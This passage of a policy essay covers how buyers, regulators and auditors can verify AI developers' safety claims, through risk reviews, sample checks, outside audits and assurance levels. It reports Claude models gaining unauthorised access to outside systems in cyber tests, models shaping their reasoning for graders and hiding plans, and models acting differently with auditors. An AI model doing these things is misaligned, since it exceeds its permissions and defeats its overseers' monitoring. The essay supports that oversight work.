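| Risk if the chance that it is capable enough rises to 50% | 0.25% | 5% |

After the model improves, the reviewer's estimate of the risk is 20 times the developer's. A reader who knew only that both had called the risk "low" would not have expected this. The most useful question about any risk report is therefore which claim its conclusion depends on and how long that claim is likely to stay true.

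Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. If the tests would miss a well-hidden problem, the developer will report "low" whether or not the problem exists, so readers learn little from the rating.

#### What unpublished material changed

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in this monitoring, one of the main safeguards. That month, METR also found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

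METR's review relied entirely on the internal report, and METR describes it as relatively lightweight, so it provides less assurance than an inspection would. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says Anthropic's feedback changed none of the review's conclusions.

A second case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public report, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the figure just below two in the private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close to two the estimate was. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's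 indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A numerical threshold does not settle such questions if the quantity is hard to measure. METR separately estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving on a combined index of benchmarks. Its main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a developer promised to act when such a measure reached 2, whoever chose the assumptions could determine whether the developer had to act.

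For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data from training and time with its researchers. It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

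Outside review also catches simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a no. METR also thought the survey had too few participants and its questions were too crude to reveal much about the risk. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

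Preparing for a reviewer can be enough to expose a mistake. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, while gathering records to share with METR in August, the company found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The original count of three seems to have been an honest error, and it might have stood for much longer without the work for METR.

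METR's reviews have also led Anthropic to revise its reports, so a reader should check which version a review covers. For example, METR (2026) separately reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an exchange of drafts, written answers and staff interviews led to changes in both the report and the review.

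#### What readers can judge without access

Readers who can't see the private material can look for admissions that hurt the developer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picks out several that Anthropic did not have to make in its August report. One is that AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Another is that training had put a lot of pressure on models to write reasoning that earned good grades. Developers read this reasoning to find out what a model is planning, and a model that learns to write what graders like may stop revealing its plans.

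These are problems a company would rather not have, unlike the trivial violations that many US companies confessed to under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy. Disclosing them makes the rest of the report more likely to be honest. But the problems also weaken the report's conclusion, because they affect the monitoring and written reasoning that help justify a rating of "low".

### What California's SB 53 requires

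California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of a developer's statements about its safety framework legally binding. Before then, a developer that misdescribed its framework risked little more than embarrassment. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

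A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If the developer makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to delete things quietly. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

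The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they are following their frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as they can without exposing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

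Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but the public does not see these reports or summaries. The law does not require an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, so the state is not yet well equipped to verify those claims.

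New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

A developer may have more than one framework, and the legal duties may not cover all of them. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In his criticism of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei again cites the need for flexibility. Before relying on a promise, a reader should check whether it appears in the document the developer published to comply with SB 53, because breaking a promise made elsewhere may not break the law.

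In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had breached its own framework. It claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which the group argued was enough to trigger those safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and had relied on indirect evidence.

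## How to check a sample of the answers

A buyer or regulator that can ask for evidence can check some of the answers as well as read them carefully. Checking every answer on a long form could take months, but a random sample of 20 gives a rough idea of how many of the others are true.

Suppose a hospital sends a developer a form that lists 125 controls. The developer says it has 105 of them and lacks 20, so its self-assessed score is 84%. The hospital has time to check 25 answers.

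### Step 1: Ask for evidence that is hard to fake

Before the developer fills in the form, the hospital should warn it that it may have to provide evidence for any "yes" answer. As an example, the table lists four kinds of evidence for a rule that only 40 named employees can copy a model's weights, ranked from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | Example | How a developer without the control could fake it | What it leaves open |
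|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The written access policy | Write a page | Whether anyone follows it |
| Dated log | Every copy made in a week that the hospital picks | Invent a week of consistent entries | Whether the log covers every server |
| Live demonstration | Someone outside the 40 tries to copy the weights while the hospital watches | Set up one server for one afternoon | What happens on other days and other servers |
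| Independent test | An outside team tries to get a copy without warning | Deceive or corrupt the team | Routes the team didn't try |

Financial auditors use a similar ranking. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, lists four ways to test a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, which is never enough by itself; watching the control in use; inspecting documents; and independently carrying out the control again.

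The auditors' list ranks watching below inspecting documents, whereas the table ranks a demonstration above a log. Auditors rank watching lower because, according to the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, it covers only one moment and people may behave differently when watched. A log is therefore better evidence that a control works every day, but a demonstration is harder to fake if the hospital chooses the account and the server on the spot. For the most important controls, it makes sense to ask for both.

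Developers can stage evidence. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver accused the start-up Delve, which automates security compliance, of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, describes an analysis of 494 leaked audit reports, 493 of which contained nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. Delve denies the allegations, saying that it supplies standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. Templates could explain the nearly identical wording, but not the further allegation that some audit conclusions existed before the period they covered had ended.

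The hospital's best protection against staging is to choose what it sees. A developer can tidy up the log for a week it picked itself, but would have to falsify a whole year of logs to prepare for any week the hospital might pick.

Some controls exist but don't work. If the product is public, outsiders can test for this without the developer's help by sampling its outputs. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, its subsidiary X and the former xAI companies over the companies' claims that the safeguards on their Grok chatbot were effective. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a non-profit had estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. In making the estimate, the non-profit did not assess whether the people shown had consented, which is central to the states' allegations.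 Anyone who samples outputs should first define exactly what counts as a failure.

### Step 2: Draw the sample after the answers are in

If the developer knows in advance which answers the hospital will check, it can be honest about those and careless about the rest. The hospital should wait for the completed form, number the controls that the developer claims to have, and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check.

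A random sample can miss the control that matters most. Before sampling, the hospital should pick out the few controls whose failure would be disastrous, such as those that protect patients' records, and check all of them. The auditing standards require more evidence for riskier controls. Signs of risk include past errors, recent changes, complexity, and dependence on one person instead of an automatic process.

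In the example, the hospital checks five critical controls and then 20 drawn at random from the other 100 the developer claims. It has to keep the results of the two groups separate. The PCAOB does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items to the rest, because hand-picked items are not typical.

A regulator that can't check every important control can check a larger share of them than of the minor ones, then correct for this by weighting the results. Each checked control counts as the number of controls in its group divided by the number checked. For example, a regulator might check 15 of 30 important controls and 10 of 70 minor ones. Each checked important control then counts as two, and each checked minor one as seven. If six important controls and one minor control fail, the estimate is 6 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 19 false claims in 100. Without weighting, the failure rate of seven in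 25 would give an estimate of 28.

### Step 3: Work out the chance of catching a false claim

Suppose that 15 of the 100 ordinary controls are missing although the developer claims them. The first control the hospital checks has an 85 in 100 chance of being there. If it is, the chance for the second is 84 in 99, then 83 in 98, and so on. Multiplying the first ten of these fractions gives 18%, so ten checks have an 82% chance of finding at least one false claim. In general, for *N* claims of which *F* are false, and *n* checks:

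chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *F*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

| Controls checked, out of 100 | If 1 claim is false | If 5 are false | If 15 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 82% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 97% |
| 30 | 30% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | Over 99% |

IANS advises companies to spot-check their own questionnaire answers by picking five to ten controls at random. A sample that size is enough to expose a form full of false claims, but it will usually miss them if there are only a handful. Even 20 checks are very likely to miss a single false claim, so the hospital doesn't rely on random selection for the critical controls.

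The figures in the table are correct only if checking a false claim always reveals the missing control. If staged evidence fools the hospital half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 15 false claims with ten checks falls from 82% to 55%. Getting better evidence can therefore help more than checking more answers.

Even if all 20 sampled controls are in place, some of the other claims may be false. The hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than 13 of the 100 claims are false.

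### Step 4: Correct the score

In the example, all five critical controls are in place, but six of the 20 sampled controls are absent. That is 30%, so the best estimate is that 30 of the 100 ordinary claims are false and 70 are true. Adding the five critical controls brings the estimate to 75 of 125 controls, or 60%, compared with the 84% the developer reported.

With only 20 checks, this estimate is very uncertain. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly for small samples, and if no checks failed it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable. For a failure rate *p* in *n* checks, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

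(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, this is (0.396 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or 0.15 to 0.52. So between about 15 and 52 of the ordinary claims are false, and the corrected score is between 42% and 72%. The true range is slightly narrower, because the hospital has already checked a fifth of the claims.

Even the top of that range is well below 84%, so the hospital can conclude that the developer's score is too high, but not by how much. If the hospital checked 40 controls and found the same failure rate, the range for false claims would narrow to between 18 and 45.

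The corrected score also depends on how the hospital counts missing records. If the developer later proves that two of the six controls were working, the failure rate drops to 20% and the corrected score rises to 68%. Setting a short deadline for producing records is fair to a disorganised developer. But if the developer refuses to show evidence for a sampled control, the hospital should count that control as absent, as it would for a blank answer, and should not draw a replacement.

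The calculation also assumes that the developer's 20 "no" answers are correct. Few developers would say they lack a control they have, but some do so by mistake, and a couple of quick checks would show whether that happened here.

### Double sampling: checking a few developers to correct the total

A regulator can apply the same idea to a whole industry through double sampling, which the statistician Aaron Tenenbein proposed in 1970. Everyone gives an answer that is cheap to collect but unreliable, and the investigator properly checks a few of these answers to learn how often each kind is wrong.

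The first section used an invented example in which 165 of 200 developers said they had a control and 35 said they didn't. Suppose a regulator inspects 33 of the yeses and finds the control at 19, then inspects 14 of the noes and finds it at two. The estimate for all 200 is:

165 × (19 ÷ 33) + 35 × (2 ÷ 14) = 95 + 5 = 100

So about half of the developers have the control, although more than four in five claim it. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. That is no better than the regulator would get by inspecting 47 developers at random and ignoring the questionnaire, because the answers were so uninformative. If a demand for evidence had cut the false yeses from 70 to 20, as in the first section, the same number of inspections would give a margin of about nine points. Double sampling therefore saves money only when the self-reports are reasonably informative.

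Such corrections can be large. US Department of Agriculture staff estimate the number of farms each year by visiting sample areas, where they first screen each piece of land from a distance for signs of farming. In 2009, staff went back to land they had screened out or whose status they had only estimated, and the results implied that the survey had missed about 580,000 farms (Sang, Lopiano and colleagues, 2013, *Adjusting for Misclassification*).

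About 500,000 of the 580,000 missing farms were on land that the staff had marked as having no farming potential. Only 6% of the places they revisited there were farms, but there was a great deal of this land. A regulator that inspects only suspicious-looking questionnaires could make the same mistake. If most forms look fine, a low error rate among them can add up to more false claims than a high rate among the few that look bad.

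Double sampling corrects the industry-wide total, but not any one developer's score. If 42% of yeses across the industry are false, cutting every developer's score by that proportion would leave honest developers with scores that are too low and those with the highest share of false yeses with scores that are still too high.

### Step 5: Decide in advance what a failed check triggers

The hospital should write down the consequences of a false answer before it draws the sample, because afterwards it will be tempted to make excuses for a supplier it has already chosen. The consequences have to be serious enough that, given the chance of detection, a supplier can expect to lose more than it gains by falsely answering yes.

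If a critical control is missing, the hospital should not buy until the developer fixes it and passes another test, however high the rest of the score is. If one or two of the 20 answers fail, the hospital could ask what caused the failures and check other answers that might share the cause, such as those from the same department. Six failures are too many to handle this way, so the developer should have to fill in the form again with evidence for every yes, or accept a decision based on the bottom of the corrected range, 42%.

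Under the PCAOB standard, a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. An access review held two days late is only a lapse, but if the review never took place, the control is absent. Failing a control also takes less evidence than passing it. One log entry of a former contractor copying the weights is enough to fail the access rule, but a week of clean entries can't prove that the rule works all year.

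Results also go out of date. Auditors who test a control partway through a year have to consider what further evidence they need for the remaining months, depending on the risk, the time left and any significant changes. For AI, the most obvious change is a new model. A test of whether a chatbot reveals patients' records applies only to the version tested, while a check on staff training may stay valid when the model changes. The contract should require the developer to tell the hospital before switching it to a new version, so that the hospital can repeat the tests that depend on the model. Varying the sample and the type of test from year to year makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the checks.

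### Using AI to pre-check the answers

An AI tool can read all 125 answers and their supporting documents in minutes, so the hospital could use one to choose which answers to check first. In researchers' tests, the best such tools read compliance documents about as well as experts.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) had ten AI models score 120 excerpts of technical documentation against the EU's AI Act on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared their scores with those of legal experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 excerpts. Some models scored too high. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o, which also scored too high, to score more harshly reduced this bias but made its scores less accurate on every other measure.

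The experts did not always agree with each other either. Three of them gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 to the same excerpt about credit scoring. An AI model wrote the excerpts about systems that don't exist, so the study measured how well models judge a document, not whether they can tell if it is true.

AI models also tend to rate risk lower than people do. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) gave five models and 50 professionals the same 18 answers from an invented supplier's security questionnaire. Most of the answers were reassuring, as suppliers' answers usually are. On a scale from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk), the models averaged 1.94 and the professionals 3.60. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87.

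Nobody can say which ratings were right, because the supplier was invented and the professionals' ratings differed widely. But the models and the professionals broadly agreed on which answers were riskier, with a correlation of 0.81. A hospital could therefore use a model to rank answers for checking, but should not let it approve a supplier because its risk rating falls below a fixed number. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, probably read better, but no model can tell from a well-written answer alone whether the access logs exist.

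Tools are easier to trust if they have to show their evidence and not just a score, because a person can check a quotation in seconds. *ES-Trace* (2026) examines the documentation of AI models that write code, and its tool must quote a passage every time it answers yes. Further checks then flag passages that don't support the answer, such as a claim with nothing specific to verify. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) turn regulations into computer code, and their system must identify the evidence before it applies a rule. They report more accurate results on privacy and data protection cases.

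A hospital could use AI and still keep the developer's documents confidential by running a freely available model on its own computers. *ReCon* (2026) ran eight such models on ordinary processors and compared them with a consensus of human experts on 93 security controls. The smaller models agreed with the experts less often.

If a regulator uses AI to grade thousands of answers, it can correct the total for the tool's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

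true share = (share accepted + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₁ is the share of true answers that the tool accepts, and *q*₀ is the share of false answers that it rejects. The regulator estimates both from a sample of answers that people have checked. If the tool accepts 90% of true answers, rejects 60% of false ones and accepts 65% of all answers, the share of true answers is (0.65 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.90 − 1), or 50%.

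The correction can make the estimate worse if the tool is poor. In this example, the bottom of the fraction is 0.5, so an error of two percentage points in the share accepted becomes an error of four points in the result. If the bottom were 0.1, because the tool could barely tell true answers from false ones, the same error would become 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one set of error rates to compare models when the grader's accuracy differs between them. The same would apply to developers, since a tool might accept more false answers from one with good technical writers. The regulator should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each developer where it can.

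Marino and colleagues also note that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a better result from the tool. The random human checks in Step 2 should therefore include answers that the tool rated as safe.

The hospital can test a vendor's grading tool itself instead of relying on the vendor's accuracy figures. It can run the tool on the 20 randomly chosen answers it has already checked, six of which are false. If the tool accepts most of those six, it is probably grading how well the answers are written rather than the controls they describe.

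## How to use outside auditors: payment, access and levels of assurance

A hospital can check some of a developer's answers itself, but no developer will let every customer read its training records or question its security staff. An outside auditor can do that once for all of them. In most industries, though, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting bad news. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest can distort audit results and tested a way to correct it.

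### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

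*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

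In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tried a different system at a random half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The rest stayed in the old system.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at the market price | A central pool, at an average of 45,000 rupees |
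| Who checked the auditor's readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

College staff back-checked the auditors' reports by independently measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically 10 days after the auditor. For comparison, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors. Many of the auditors' false readings at these plants were just below the limit.

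Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The 29% is a share of all readings, including those from clean plants, so auditors passed a larger share of the readings that should have failed. If 60% of readings were truly over the limit, for example, auditors would have passed 48% of those under the old system and 10% under the new one. Assuming that clean plants always passed, a pass would have had a likelihood ratio of about 2 under the old system and 10 under the new.

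The same audit firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the company they audited paid them and checked their work, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held in comparisons of each firm's reports under the two systems. This matters for AI, where much of the argument is about auditors' qualifications, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified.

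The researchers introduced the four changes together, so nobody can say which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could keep a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Back-checks would have little effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would win business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The researchers also have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that accuracy pay brought a further improvement in the second year.

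The new system had no effect on plants that avoided the audit altogether. In both groups, roughly three in ten filed no report.

### What AI auditing could copy

AI developers could adopt most of Gujarat's system. An independent body could collect fees from them, assign each one an auditor, and send a second team to repeat some of the checks. If the first team reported that only 40 employees could copy a model's weights, the second could ask for the access logs from a different week and try to log in with a former contractor's account.

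Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy, because it relies on an agreed measurement. When two readings of sulphur dioxide from the same chimney differ widely, one is probably wrong. But two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because the result depends on the tools, memory and computing budget they give it. OpenAI made this point in a May 2026 guide to outside evaluations, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification of AI, so it has an interest in the subject.

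A model may also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models changed their behaviour depending on whom they believed they were talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give AI companies' employees more cautious answers. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A factory can also clean up before an auditor's visit, but an unannounced back-check can catch it.

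Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits questions about controls, such as whether a former contractor's account still works. It could do harm on questions such as whether the risk of catastrophe is low, because auditors would earn the most by guessing the second team's conclusion.

Back-checks also deter less when an auditor has few clients. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 plants a year. If it faked all 15 reports and each had a one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be checked was 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵). An AI auditor that faked a report for its only client would face just a 20% chance. But there are so few leading developers that a scheme could back-check every audit.

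Honest reports would probably not have reduced pollution in Gujarat without a regulator that could punish the plants. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a similar point about AI in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Bogen says outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what the testers find.

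### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can report only on what it could examine. An audit's level of assurance is how much confidence it supports, given what the auditor could see and what it had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most capable systems. The table's last column applies them to an invented case in which a developer claims that no former contractor can copy its model weights.

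| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | How it might check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly one system, largely through information from the company | Much of what the company tells it | Reads an access list that the company supplies |
| AAL-2 | More unpublished material, and risks across the company | Some of the company's statements | Interviews engineers and chooses which logs to read |
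| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Searches for copies of the weights that the company did not mention |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any serious deception | Nothing that could hide a serious problem | Could tell if the company had altered its logs and coached its staff |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports probably belong near AAL-1, since they used unpublished material but relied mainly on what the company supplied.

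The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. One difficulty is that an auditor can inspect only the servers it knows about. To rule out serious deception, it would have to confirm that it had seen every copy of a model, and that the model it tested was the one the company uses. It would also have to avoid becoming a security risk, because its access would be valuable to a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would then need a reason to trust the summary. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and early trials of both levels.

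The assurance level matters most when an audit finds nothing wrong. Suppose half of the developers that claim to have a certain control do have it, and an auditor always passes those that do. If an AAL-1 audit catches 30% of the false claims, a clean result raises the chance that the control exists from 50% to 59%. The chance rises to 71% if an AAL-2 audit catches 60%, and to 95% if an AAL-4 audit catches 95%. These catch rates are made up. A buyer who reads "no issues found" without knowing the level can't tell which of the resulting chances is closest.

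Some of the paper's authors have a stake in more auditing. Their employers include METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models; UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification; and the AI Underwriting Company, which is involved in certifying AI agents.

### Who chooses and who pays

Letting a developer choose its auditor is a problem even if every auditor is honest, because careful assessors often disagree. Suppose four honest auditors each independently have a 30% chance of passing a weak developer. If the developer can quietly approach all four and publish the best result, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would prevent this. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a cooling-off period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer.

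Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small and can become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. For example, an assessor with an annual budget of $5 million would have to cut it by two-fifths if it lost a developer that pays it $2 million a year. Paying assessors from a common pool, as in Gujarat, would remove this threat, provided the developers didn't control the pool. A policy framework described by Fathom would combine pooled funding with licences for evaluators and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones.

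An assessor that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". It is worth asking any auditor whether it could survive if the developer never worked with it again, though this answer is also a self-assessment.

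Allegations about evaluators' ties often extend to friendships, former jobs and shared funders. Such ties to a developer are a good reason to discount favourable findings about its work but a poor reason to discount unfavourable ones, because the auditor has little motive to invent faults. The reverse is true of ties to a competitor.

### What the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to models' inner workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff. How much access they get would depend on the scope and level of the audit. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

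Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving it none. An engineer can mention in passing that the access list leaves out a research cluster, an omission the auditor might never discover from the files.

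But the closer auditors get to a company, the harder it may be for them to criticise it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects evaluators to join the Friday drinks and befriend the people they are supposed to judge.

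A Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) report on AI auditing describes the same trade-off, in which privileged access to a company makes a thorough assessment possible, but the people who have it are usually the least independent. Replacing the evaluators every few years might help, although Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors there from filing false reports. A better safeguard would be to have a second team, based outside the company, back-check the first team's work.

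### What the audit covers

Developers sometimes hire outside assessors for work other than checking their claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes one use of assessors as "supplementation", in which outsiders provide specialist skills or extra staff for a developer's internal tests. This work is useful, but a developer that has used assessors only in this way can still truthfully write that it worked with third-party assessors, so a buyer should ask which claims the assessors checked.

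An audit can also be too narrow. An auditor might correctly report that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons but miss that the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected research server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

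The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example, because the law's scope is too narrow to change much. Narrow audits also encourage box-ticking, because an auditor working from a fixed list has no reason to look beyond it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and widen the scope when they find a problem.

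### Who publishes, and how long a result lasts

Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

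Some redaction seems unavoidable, since a full description of a security flaw would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, a regulator. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Ideally, the auditor would also have the right to state publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, so that readers would know something was missing that the auditor thought mattered.

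Because an audit's findings can go out of date within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. An auditor might write, for instance:

> This finding applies to version 4.1 with web access turned off. It expires on 30 June, or earlier if the developer releases a new version, turns on web access or has a serious security incident.

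They would combine occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of the rest. Some commercial schemes already repeat their tests. One new certification for AI agents includes retesting every quarter, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits.

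### The White House accord

The main current commitment to outside auditing in the US is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

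1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
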